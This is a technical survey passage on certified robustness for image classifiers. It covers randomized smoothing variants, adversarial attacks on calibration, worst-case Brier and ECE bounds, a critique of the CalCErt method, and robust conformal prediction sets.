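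Chiang and colleagues developed the method for object detectors, which output the coordinates of a box around each object. They tested it on YOLOv3, a standard detector, with 5,000 photographs from the MS-COCO collection, σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. They counted a detection as certified if its label could not change and the worst possible box still overlapped the true one by at least half.

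Average precision, which combines missed objects and false detections, was 49% for the original detector and 32% after smoothing. The guaranteed value under attack was 4%. An actual attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects found by 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is very loose. But the attack estimated its direction from only five noisy samples at a time, and a stronger attack might do more damage.

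### Outputs that fall into clusters

Neither a mean nor a single median describes outputs with several distinct possibilities. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that may turn before another vehicle passes or wait for it. The average of the two predicted paths is one the car would never take.

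Figueiredo and colleagues' method groups the outputs on noisy copies into clusters, discards a fixed share of extreme values in each cluster and averages the rest. It then picks one cluster's average at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that this output stays within chosen regions for every input change up to a given length. To derive it, they apply the mean-based bound to the share of outputs in each cluster and each region, then take the worst combination of cluster sizes. The bound covers an output computed from a finite number of noisy copies, not just the ideal average.

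On driving simulator data, the predicted distribution of paths was on average 27% closer to the true one than with trimmed averaging over all outputs. In a simulated drone controller, the method reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method. These figures measure the usefulness of the predictions rather than the strength of the certificates.

### The gradient of the smoothed score

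The worst case for the mean-based bound is a function that drops from 1 to 0 at a plane. This function also has the steepest slope possible for its smoothed score, so a network whose smoothed score has a smaller slope at x cannot be this function.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, worked out what the worst case is then. It is a function that equals 1 in a slab between two parallel planes and 0 outside. Let e be the smoothed score at x and G the length of its gradient there, which is the slope in the steepest direction. One first finds the number a that solves

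φ(Φ⁻¹(a + e)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σG

where φ is again the normal bell curve. The bound is then

smoothed score at x′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + e) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r)

If G is at its maximum, a is 0 and the formula reduces to the mean-based bound. If G is 0, the slab is centered on x, and for a smoothed score of 0.8 and r = 1 the bound rises from 0.44 to 0.60. The table shows the largest r at which the smoothed score is guaranteed to stay above one half.

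| Smoothed score at x | Mean only | Mean and a gradient of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The last column shows the most that this measurement can add. The gradient can be zero even if low scores don't surround x evenly, because low scores in just two regions on opposite sides of x can balance each other. Levine and colleagues prove that the score and its gradient can't give a better bound, so they regard the modest gain as a fundamental limit.

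Measuring G is expensive. By Stein's lemma, the gradient is the mean of η · f(x + η)/σ², so the dot products of such terms from independent pairs of noisy copies give an estimate of G². The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. On handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, certificates improved significantly only with 10 million copies. (The paper states at one point that a lower limit on G is enough. The bound falls as G grows, so a certificate needs an upper limit.)

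Mohapatra and colleagues independently found the same certificate, with an estimate of G whose computation grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates. Even with 200,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, the Euclidean label radius improved only marginally. The gains were larger for attacks limited to the red values of each pixel, because the gradient certificate reaches farther in directions where the score does not fall steeply, and a restricted attack may be unable to follow the steepest direction.

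A cheaper test for low scores on both sides of x is to run the network on the opposite copies x + η and x − η. Levine and colleagues call this dipole smoothing. Let C be the mean of f(x + η) · f(x − η), and let D = e − C. Their bound is

smoothed score at x′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(D) − r) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C)/2) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C)/2) − r)

Suppose 80% of the noisy copies vote for "cat" and r = 1. If the wrong votes always come in opposite pairs, the bound on the vote share is 0.60, the same as when the gradient is zero. If wrong votes are unrelated to the votes opposite them, the bound is 0.46. If wrong votes are never opposite each other, it is 0.44, no better than the mean-based bound.

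The number of runs dipole smoothing needs doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, but each pair of runs counts as only one independent sample. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with σ = 0.25, dipole smoothing improved label radii modestly, especially with a million runs per image. Most of the improvement was on images with small radii. Radii that were already large sometimes shrank, typically by less than 1%.

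### Votes at a second noise level

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a second kind of noise, usually weaker, for half of the runs. The bound is again a minimum over functions with values between 0 and 1, but these functions must now match the vote shares under both kinds of noise.

Suppose that 20% of the votes are wrong under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the worst case for the mean-based bound, all inputs beyond a plane at distance 0.84σ get a wrong vote. At a second, weaker noise level of 0.8σ, 15% of the votes would then be wrong. If the program finds almost no wrong votes at this second level, the network cannot be that worst case.

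With many coordinates, however, the lengths of Gaussian noise vectors at two strengths hardly overlap. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of 13.9, give or take about 0.2, and noise with σ = 0.2 has a length of about 11.1. A network could make all its errors at distances near 13.9, which the weaker noise almost never reaches. Li and colleagues therefore use a generalized Gaussian noise whose length varies much more, by about 20% in their CIFAR-10 setting. The bound no longer has a formula in terms of Φ, so they compute it numerically.

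They also prove that if every vote is right within a large enough ball around x, the certified radius grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, whereas the vote-based radius doesn't grow at a fixed vote share. For most of the 89 ImageNet images they checked, nearly all votes were right up to some distance from the image, and then the share of right votes dropped sharply. But no finite sample can confirm that every vote in the ball is right, and in their simulations sampling error quickly suppressed the radius's growth.

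The tests used 100,000 runs per image, half for each kind of noise, with α/2 for each vote share. The table shows the share of 1,000 test images with a correct and certified label, for networks trained on noisy images. The first number is based on votes under one kind of noise, and the second on votes under both.

| Dataset | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% → 97.0% | 88.4% → 89.8% | 25.5% → 34.1% |
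| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% → 42.7% | 18.9% → 20.6% | 4.1% → 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 47.0% → 48.4% | 33.2% → 35.3% | 13.7% → 18.7% |

Both numbers in each pair are for the generalized noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, combined with strong training methods and the usual vote certificate, gives similar or slightly better results. So double sampling improves the certificate for a given smoothed classifier, but it did not produce a better classifier overall.

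Splitting the runs between two kinds of noise reduces the certified radius when the votes are already unanimous. For ordinary Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, halving both the number of runs and α lowers the largest possible vote radius from 0.95 to 0.90. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues therefore skip the second kind of noise if all of the first 50,000 votes are correct, and use the remaining runs on the original noise.

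### Noise levels that vary by input

All these methods use one σ, fixed in advance, for every input, although some images tolerate much stronger noise than others. The bounds assume the same noise at x and x′, but if σ were chosen separately for each image, an attacker who changes the image might also change σ.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses σ from a short list, and a certificate on its output guarantees that this choice stays the same within a radius R₁. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies the label within a radius R₂. Inside the smaller of the two radii, σ cannot change, so the usual bound applies. If R₁ = 0.6 and R₂ = 0.4, the label is certified within 0.4. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up.

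The method needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues report that, compared with earlier variable-noise methods on CIFAR-10, it certified 15.6% more images at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% more at 0.75 and 15.7% more at 1.0, in relative terms. Some of those earlier methods store a region and its σ for each input they process, so their outputs depend on previous inputs.

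### From labels to confidence values

Most of these methods were built for labels, but their proofs often cover more than that.

| Method | Certified in the published tests | Use for a confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Box coordinates and labels | Lower bound on the median score |
| Clustered smoothing | Probability that an output stays in given regions | No direct bound on the smoothed score |
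| Gradient | Label | Bound holds, but the proven sampling error covers only votes |
| Dipole smoothing | Label | Bound holds for scores |
| Double sampling | Label | Bound holds, but scores need a different sampling inequality |
| Noise that varies by input | Label | Usual confidence bounds hold within R₁ |

Simply replacing votes with scores can waste information. If "cat" scores 0.8 on every noisy copy, C is 0.64 and the dipole bound at r = 1 is 0.46, while the distribution-based bound is 0.80. The dipole bound is lower because it must also hold for a network that scores 1 on some copies and 0 on others.

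One can avoid this loss by treating each score level as a separate vote, as in the distribution-based bound, and adding up the results. The network in the earlier example scores 0.9 in a slab centered on x and 0.4 outside it. 80% of the noisy copies reach each level between 0.4 and 0.9, and the gradient of that share is zero. The gradient bound at r = 1 keeps the share at 0.60 or more, so the smoothed score is at least 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. This is the network's true worst value, while the distribution-based bound alone gives 0.619. A real network would require a gradient estimate at every level, and even one takes a lot of computation.

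## Whether a certified score can be trusted as a probability under attack

A confidence certificate limits how far the averaged score of one input can move under attack. To read that score as a probability, a user also needs scores to match accuracy across many predictions. Tight limits on each score don't guarantee this match.

Suppose a network gives its predictions on 100 loan applications a score of 0.8 each, and 80 of those predictions are correct, so its calibration error is zero. Label certificates guarantee that no label changes under attack, and confidence certificates guarantee that every score stays between 0.7 and 0.9. An attacker who knows the right answers lowers the scores of the 80 correct predictions to 0.7 and raises those of the 20 wrong ones to 0.9. Both guarantees still hold, but accuracy is now 100% at a score of 0.7 and 0% at a score of 0.9. The expected calibration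 error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy, is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

An attacker who can't tell which labels are right does much less damage. About 80% of the labels in each large group are still right whichever scores this attacker raises or lowers, so the ECE stays near 0.1 or below.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv present what they believe is the first algorithm that can attack any network's confidence scores without changing its labels. The algorithm calculates which small change to the input moves the top score fastest. It then changes the input to lower the score when the network's label is right and raise it when the label is wrong. If a step would change the label, the algorithm shrinks the step and tries again.

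The network's accuracy therefore stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. The changes to the inputs can also be smaller than in an ordinary attack, because no input has to cross a class boundary.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans only where its model is most confident. An attacker could raise the confidence scores of applicants whom the model wrongly expects to repay and lower those of reliable applicants. In their strongest test on an ImageNet classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong after the attack. They acknowledge that the attacker must know the true label of every input, which is a weakness for large-scale use.

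*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) reports tests of four attacks on confidence scores. The first lowers every score, the second raises every score, and the third moves each score toward a random target. The fourth, which was the most harmful, lowers the scores of correct predictions and raises those of wrong ones. For a network with accuracy q and K classes, it could in theory raise the expected calibration error (ECE) to 1 − q/K, because the top score can't fall below 1/K. That limit is 0.99 for a ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The attack raised this network's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 without access to its weights, using a median of about 42 queries per image.

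Standard detectors often missed these attacks. On CIFAR-100, three detectors had AUROCs of 90% to 100% against an ordinary label attack, but only 55% to 89% against the version that targets calibration.

Recalibration on clean images didn't help either. With temperature scaling, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.034 before the attack and 0.643 after it. Training on attacked images reduced the ECE after the attack to 0.431, but accuracy fell to 79%. The best result, 0.218, came from a method that moves every score into a higher and narrower range. This works mainly because most labels are right. Wrong labels that the attack has pushed to high scores still have high scores afterward.

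Obadinma and colleagues also computed Kumar and colleagues' lower bound on the smoothed score for attacked images, and it did not differ significantly from the bound for the original images. This is weak evidence of protection, because added noise can disrupt a perturbation designed for an unsmoothed network. A harder test would attack the smoothed score itself.

Emde and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in four ways, changing each color value by at most 2/255. The table shows the ECE, computed with the same number of predictions in each bin, for an ordinary network and for one trained on attacked images.

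| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the score of the true class | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raise the score of the true class | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lower the score of the predicted class | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the score of the predicted class | 23.72% | 0.91% |

An attack that lowers the true class's score reduces confidence in correct labels and tends to increase it in wrong ones. On the ordinary network, this attack did nearly twice as much damage as the two attacks that don't use the true label, which is consistent with the loan example.

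Adversarial training limited how much the attacks increased calibration error, but the network had a higher error before any attack. It was apparently underconfident, since raising every predicted score almost removed the error and lowering the scores increased it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had an ECE of 20.69% without an attack, higher than the ordinary network's ECE under the worst of the four attacks (18.79%).

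Emde and colleagues give a second motive for such attacks. Operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration and may withdraw a model whose calibration gets worse, so an attacker could shut down a service just by disturbing the model's confidence scores.

These attacks lie mostly outside the region that the certificates cover. An ImageNet photograph cropped to the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and changing each by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 3.0, while the certified radii below are mostly 1 or less. Calibration is vulnerable to these attacks, and a certificate at radius 0.5 would not rule them out.

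### A worst-case Brier score

Emde and colleagues use certificates for single inputs to bound miscalibration over a whole set. Each input's certificate guarantees that within radius R, the predicted label doesn't change and the score stays between l and u. An attacker limited to that radius therefore can't make a right prediction wrong. Let c be 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

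The Brier score, the mean squared gap between score and c, is then easy to maximize. Each prediction contributes its own term, and the worst score is as far from c as the interval allows. That is the lower limit for a right label and the upper limit for a wrong one:

worst-case Brier score = (1/N) · Σ_n [c_n · (1 − l_n)² + (1 − c_n) · u_n²]

Here is the calculation for four hypothetical predictions.

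| Label | Score | Certified interval | Worst score | Squared gap before | Squared gap at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.640 |

The Brier score is 0.125 without an attack and at most 0.278 under any attack within the radius. Emde and colleagues call this bound tight, which is true if only the intervals are known. But the intervals allow for the worst network that fits the samples, so the actual network's score may never reach 0.278.

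Sampling error has little effect on this average. Each label guarantee and each interval has a small probability of failing, but even 20 invalid certificates among 10,000 images could change the Brier score by at most 0.002.

A more important problem is that Emde and colleagues take the label from the majority vote but the score from the class with the highest smoothed score. These classes can differ, so the system can show one class's label with another class's score. Using the smoothed scores for both would avoid this.

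### A worst-case calibration error

The ECE is harder to maximize because errors in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose one prediction is right, with a score that the attacker can set anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75, and another is wrong, with a score from 0.45 to 0.58. The Brier score is highest when the scores are 0.55 and 0.58. With bins of width 0.1, both fall in the same bin, where underconfidence offsets overconfidence and the ECE is only 0.065. If the attacker raises the first score to 0.60, that score is closer to the truth but moves into the next bin, and the ECE rises to (0.40 + 0.58)/2 = 0.49.

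An attacker therefore has to choose a bin for every prediction as well as a score inside that bin. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable a_{n,m} is 1 if prediction n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, and z_{n,m} is the score it would have there. The task is to maximize

(1/N) · Σ_m | Σ_n a_{n,m} · (c_n − z_{n,m}) |

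Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its score must lie both in that bin and in its certified interval. If the interval and the bin don't overlap, a_{n,m} must be 0.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the constraints with two predictions and three equal bins. The first is right and has an interval from 0.1 to 0.6, so it can't fall in the top bin. The second is wrong and has an interval from 0.5 to 0.9, so it can't fall in the bottom bin. That leaves four assignments, few enough to check by hand.

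| Bin of the right prediction | Bin of the wrong prediction | Largest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Middle | 0.78 |
| Bottom | Top | 0.90 |
| Middle | Middle | 0.13 |
| Middle | Top | 0.78 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.775 without an attack, when the scores are 0.23 and 0.78, and rises to 0.90 in the worst case, when the scores are 0.1 and 0.9.

Checking every assignment is impossible for a real test set, because even 2,000 predictions with two reachable bins each give 2^2000 combinations. Emde and colleagues instead use a numerical solver called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers). It first lets each a_{n,m} take fractional values, then alternates between improving the bins and the scores while penalties push the fractions toward 0 or 1. A run on 7,000 predictions with 15 bins takes less than two minutes.

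ADMM is proven to converge to the best solution for convex problems, but this problem is not convex. The solver returns one permitted set of scores and its ECE, which is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A certificate must be an upper bound, so Emde and colleagues call the result the approximate certified calibration error.

They ran the ADMM solver with 16 different settings and kept the largest result. They also compared it with two alternatives, the scores that maximize the Brier score and gradient ascent on a smooth version of the ECE. ADMM found errors up to about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent did. Gradient ascent therefore missed a lot, but the comparison doesn't show how far ADMM's own result is below the true maximum.

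The worst-case Brier score supplies a proven ceiling, although Emde and colleagues don't use it this way. Cancellation within a bin can only reduce the ECE, so the ECE is never larger than the average gap between c and the score. The average gap, in turn, is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap. Therefore

worst-case ECE ≤ √(worst-case Brier score)

For the four predictions above, the upper bound is √0.278 = 0.53. Averaging the worst gaps directly gives a tighter bound of 0.49. Both bounds hold for any choice of bins and can be computed without a solver.

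### Inputs without a certified label

Emde and colleagues include an input in the calculation at radius R only if its label has a certificate at R. Without that certificate, an attacker might change a correct label to an incorrect one with a high score, and the formulas above would not hold.

The resulting figures describe only the inputs with the most stable labels. Suppose half of a test set has certified labels and a worst-case Brier score of 0.25. If nothing limits the scores on the other half, the squared gap for each of those inputs could be as high as 1, and the worst-case Brier score for the whole set would be 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625.

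The set also shrinks as the radius grows, so figures at different radii are for different images. Emde and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 calculation on a fixed set of images whose labels were certified at every radius shown. Their worst-case Brier score was much lower than the score for all images with certified labels at the given radius, and it rose little at small and medium radii. The excluded images probably have even higher worst-case Brier scores.

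A deployed system can't simply restrict itself to the inputs that the bound covers, because the bound refers to a list of original inputs and the system receives inputs that an attacker may already have changed. The attacker can reduce the label radius of a reliable prediction until the prediction fails the system's test. The predictions that pass under attack may then be less well calibrated, as a group, than the predictions on the original list.

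Calibration measured on a test set may also not hold for future inputs. Emde and colleagues note that their method approximates a limit on the estimated ECE of the data at hand, not on the true ECE of the population. The true ECE is hard to bound even without an attacker. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes a method that perturbs a classifier's output probabilities to make a guarantee possible, but the method still needs about 10 million samples to determine the calibration error to within about 0.02. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and Emde and colleagues used 500 from ImageNet.

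### Results and adversarial calibration training

The first experiments used Cohen and colleagues' networks, 100,000 noisy copies per image, and the mean-based bound. For networks with little noise, the worst-case Brier score roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25. With stronger noise it rose by less than half, but from a higher starting point.

Emde and colleagues then tried to improve these figures through training. Salman and colleagues had trained smoothed classifiers on images altered to increase the usual training loss. Adversarial calibration training still trains the network on that loss, but alters the images to increase either the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE over a batch of images. Both versions start from Salman and colleagues' finished networks and continue for ten passes through the training data.

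The table shows the approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10, now using the distribution-based bound. For each method and radius, it gives the lowest value among networks whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the best.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Salman's networks | Same method, trained further | Brier version | ECE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.99% | 9.97% | 10.06% |
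| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.15% | 27.07% | 27.22% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 42.72% | 41.32% | 42.16% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 51.71% | 52.13% | 47.08% |

The fourth column, taken from an appendix, shows that most of the gain at radius 0.5 comes from additional training of the old kind. At radius 1.0, the ECE version lowers the figure by 9.3 percentage points, but about half of that reduction also appears without calibration attacks. Each kind of further training had 16 settings per starting network, so selecting the best result may account for some of the remaining differences.

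For Salman's networks, the certified Brier scores give proven upper bounds of 29.5%, 33.1%, 53.8% and 60.2% at the four radii. At radius 0.05, the true worst case within the intervals could be nearly three times the solver's answer. From radius 0.2 on, the solver's answer is within about five points of the bound, so the lack of a proof makes little practical difference.

An error near 47% at radius 1.0 is too large for the scores to be useful as probabilities in the worst case. A system that gave every predicted label a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 50% under any attack that doesn't change the labels. The best network's guarantee is hardly better, and it applies only to images with certified labels. At radius 0.05, a solver gives an error of about 10%, but a change of that size is small even for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Spread evenly, it changes each color value by about a quarter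 of a step on the 255-step scale.

The ECE version also helped on three other collections of small images. At radius 1.0, the figure fell from 48.0% to 43.8% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), from 60.2% to 49.7% on photographs of house numbers, and from 60.5% to 53.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the methods lowered the figure by only one or two percentage points, and the lowest figure at radius 1.0 was 64.2%.

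Across all the networks, higher certified accuracy went with better certified calibration at small radii but worse at large radii. Emde and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a large gap between the top class and the runner-up extends the label guarantee but encourages overconfidence.

### A slope at one point is not a limit over a ball

Smoothing requires thousands of noisy runs and a network that tolerates noise. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper method for classifiers of medical images that works on any differentiable network without noise or retraining. They sort predictions into bins by score and state a separate limit for each bin:

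gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + ε + L · R

Here ε is an allowance for sampling error, and L is meant to be an upper bound on how fast the score can change with the input. Fillioux and colleagues calculate the length of the score's gradient (its steepest slope) at each image in the bin and set L to the largest value.

L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the ball to guarantee that the score changes by no more than L · R. The gradient at the center gives the slope only at that point. Softmax makes the difference between that slope and the steepest one largest for confident predictions, because its curve is nearly flat close to 1.

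Suppose a network with two classes gives "healthy" a score of 0.99, so the "healthy" logit leads the other by 4.6. In the worst direction, this lead shrinks steadily by 40 per unit of distance. The slope of the score at the image is therefore 0.99 × 0.01 × 40 ≈ 0.4. For R = 0.1, an estimate based on this slope gives a fall of 0.04, to 0.95. The lead actually falls to 0.6 and the score to 0.64. The steepest slope in the ball is about 9.2, which gives a valid but loose limit of 0.92 on the change.

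Using the largest gradient in a bin adds some slack, but the argument still fails because each gradient gives the slope only at one input, not across the perturbation ball around it. Smoothing avoids this problem because the slope of the averaged score is provably bounded at every input.

Fillioux and colleagues state that the gradient is a first-order approximation but present the result as a certificate. They list as a limitation that L can be too large, which makes the bound loose, but not that it can be too small. They also say that randomized smoothing gives no guarantees on confidence or calibration, which overlooks the work of Kumar and colleagues and of Emde and colleagues.

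Fillioux and colleagues derive the allowance ε from Hoeffding's inequality, which they use to limit the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. The inequality covers chance differences between a sample and its population, not changes that an attacker makes. For a bin with 1,000 images and α = 0.05, ε is 0.043, but if an attack flips half of the correct predicted labels in a bin with 90% accuracy, accuracy falls by 0.45. The argument would need certified labels to hold, as in the method of Emde and colleagues. Because some bins contain few images, Fillioux and colleagues also replace the separate allowances with a single one, which can be too small for those bins.

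The bounds were tested on 11 collections of medical images at R = 0.1, using random noise and four standard attacks. Coverage is the share of bins in which the measured gap stayed within the bound. On the eight collections where training and test images were alike, coverage for vision transformers was between 0.90 and 0.99. Two simpler methods, which use the calibration error measured on perturbed validation images as the bound, mostly had coverage between 0.3 and 0.5.

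A coverage of 0.90 means that one bin in ten exceeded its supposed worst case during the test. Some of these violations may be due to chance, since bins with few test images give unreliable estimates. But the tests used a few known attacks designed to change labels, and an attack designed to maximize the calibration error in a bin could lower coverage further. For the two smaller transformers, coverage was 0.98 or 0.99 under random noise and 0.90 or 0.91 under three of the four attacks.

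Loose bounds also make high coverage easier to reach, and a bound of 1 would always hold. For the same two transformers, the bound and the measured gap differed by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. Coverage was usually lower on three collections of organ scans whose test images differed from the training images, and for a ResNet-18 it was between 0.23 and 0.57.

CalCErt can't establish that a score will not change. It may still be useful for comparing networks or finding bins that are sensitive to small changes, since a large gradient at an image shows that its score can change quickly.

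A quick test can provide a guarantee if its errors have a known limit. For example, the label test of Zargarbashi and colleagues keeps its average rate of false approvals below a chosen value. CalCErt does not similarly check how often L · R is too small, so its failure rate against an untested attack is unknown.

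## Turning certified scores into prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the true label, even when confidence scores are poor estimates of the chance that a label is right. The basic guarantee covers only unaltered inputs, but bounds on the smoothed score can extend it to inputs that an attacker has changed.

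### From held-out examples to a set of labels

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and n labeled examples not used in its training. These examples are called the calibration set, although the method doesn't make the scores calibrated in the earlier sense. The method has three steps.

1. Compute a conformity score for the true label of each calibration example. The simplest choice is the softmax score.
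2. Choose a miscoverage rate β, the allowed share of sets that omit the true label. Sort the n scores and take the k-th lowest as the threshold q, where k is β(n + 1) rounded down.
3. For a new input, output every label with a score of at least q.

With 99 examples and β = 0.1, q is the tenth lowest score. If q is 0.20, a photograph with scores of 0.50 for "cat", 0.25 for "fox" and less than 0.20 for everything else gets the set {cat, fox}.

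The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The score of the new input's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It falls below q only if it is one of the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10%. In general,

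P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − β

This probability is called the coverage. The argument doesn't require a calibrated network, or even an accurate one. If a network gave ten classes random scores, its sets would still contain the true label 90% of the time, but they would have nine labels on average. A better network gives smaller sets at the same coverage, so papers compare methods by average set size.

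### How an attack breaks coverage and a bound restores it

An attacker can push the true label's score below q. The altered input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the guarantee fails. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that very small attacks reduced the coverage of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to almost zero. With smoothed scores, coverage fell slowly even without correction.

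To restore the guarantee, one calibrates q on smoothed scores and then computes, for each label, an upper bound on its smoothed score over all inputs within distance R of the received input x′. The original input x lies within that distance, so the bound also holds at x. The robust set contains every label whose upper bound is at least q. If the true label's smoothed score at x is at least q, its upper bound at x′ is too. The robust set for x′ therefore contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for x does, which happens with probability at least 1 − β.

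The table shows this for a photograph of a fox, with q = 0.20 and r = R/σ = 0.5. The last column is the mean-based upper bound.

| Label | Smoothed score before attack | Smoothed score after attack | Upper bound on the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Fox | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Dog | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Wolf | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Lynx | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

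Before the attack, the ordinary set is {cat, fox}. The attack shrinks it to {cat}, which omits the true label, "fox". The robust set is {cat, fox, dog}, which restores "fox" but also includes the wrong label "dog". The system can't detect whether an input has been altered, so it uses the robust set for every input. For the unaltered photograph, that set also has three labels instead of two.

### From the mean-based bound to the distribution-based bound

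Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano introduced this approach in 2021 in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, using the mean-based bound. They took Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score as the conformity score. An attack can change this value by at most R/σ, so lowering the threshold by R/σ is enough to preserve the coverage guarantee. In the example, the threshold drops from Φ⁻¹(0.20) = −0.84 to −1.34, which corresponds to a smoothed score of 0.09. The same three labels as before score at least 0.09.

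Gendler and colleagues treated the estimated scores as exact. In 2024, Yan, Romano and Weng found that accounting for sampling error makes the prediction sets contain every label. They made the method usable again with a new conformity score based on ranks.

Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) replaced the mean-based bound with the distribution-based bound of Kumar and colleagues and called the resulting sets CDF-aware. Suppose the scores for "dog" on noisy copies of the altered photograph are spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.16. The distribution-based upper bound is then 0.13 instead of 0.25, so "dog" is removed from the set. "Fox" must stay because no valid upper bound can be lower than its original score of 0.25.

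The bounds can also be computed on the calibration set instead of the test inputs. Each calibration image gets a lower bound on the true label's smoothed score under attack, and the threshold is set from these worst-case scores. A new image's worst-case score is exchangeable with them, and its actual score after an attack can't be lower than its worst case. The coverage guarantee therefore holds without computing any bounds for the new image. On ImageNet, bounding the test inputs would take 1,000 bounds per image, one for each class.

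In tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a network of research papers, CDF-aware sets were smaller than mean-based sets at every radius. With 10,000 noisy copies per input and no allowance for sampling error, the mean-based sets were two to three times as large at the larger radii, especially on ImageNet and the paper network. With an allowance for sampling error, CDF-aware sets on CIFAR-10 still stayed small on average, while mean-based sets grew to include almost all ten labels at large radii.

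Allowing for sampling error still makes the prediction sets much larger. In a related test, the attacker could alter every calibration image by up to 0.25, and the threshold had to account for that. The average CDF-aware set had 4.5 labels without the allowance for sampling error and 7.3 with it.

An attacker can also corrupt the calibration labels. Flipping two labels in a CIFAR-10 calibration set of 100 to 150 images lowered coverage from 89.7% to 85.9%. Zargarbashi and colleagues restored it to 90.1% by using the lowest threshold that the correct labels could have produced, assuming at most two had been flipped. The average prediction set grew only from 1.41 to 1.62 labels.

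### One threshold in place of the whole distribution

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, produces smaller prediction sets from less information. It records only whether each noisy copy's score reaches a fixed level s, instead of averaging the scores. The share of copies that reach s is the quantity p_s from the distribution-based bound, used here at a single level.

For each calibration image, BinCP finds the highest level that the true label's score reaches on at least 60% of the noisy copies. The conformal threshold s is the appropriate low quantile of these levels. For β = 0.1, at least 90% of unaltered images have a true label that reaches s on at least 60% of the copies. An attack with r = 1 can reduce a 60% share to no less than Φ(0.25 − 1) ≈ 23%, so the robust set contains every label that reaches s on at least 23% of the copies. The method is closely related to median smoothing,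 which would use 50% instead of 60%.

The method needs only one certificate, the 23%, because it is the same for every image. The scores also don't have to be bounded, so logits would work too.

The table shows average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for a target coverage of 90%, with coverage on unaltered images in parentheses. Both methods used 2,000 noisy copies per input and allowed for sampling error.

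| σ | Radius | CDF-aware sets | BinCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.2 (96.0%) | 2.0 (95.0%) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.8 (97.9%) | 2.4 (96.9%) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.8 (99.9%) | 3.5 (98.9%) |
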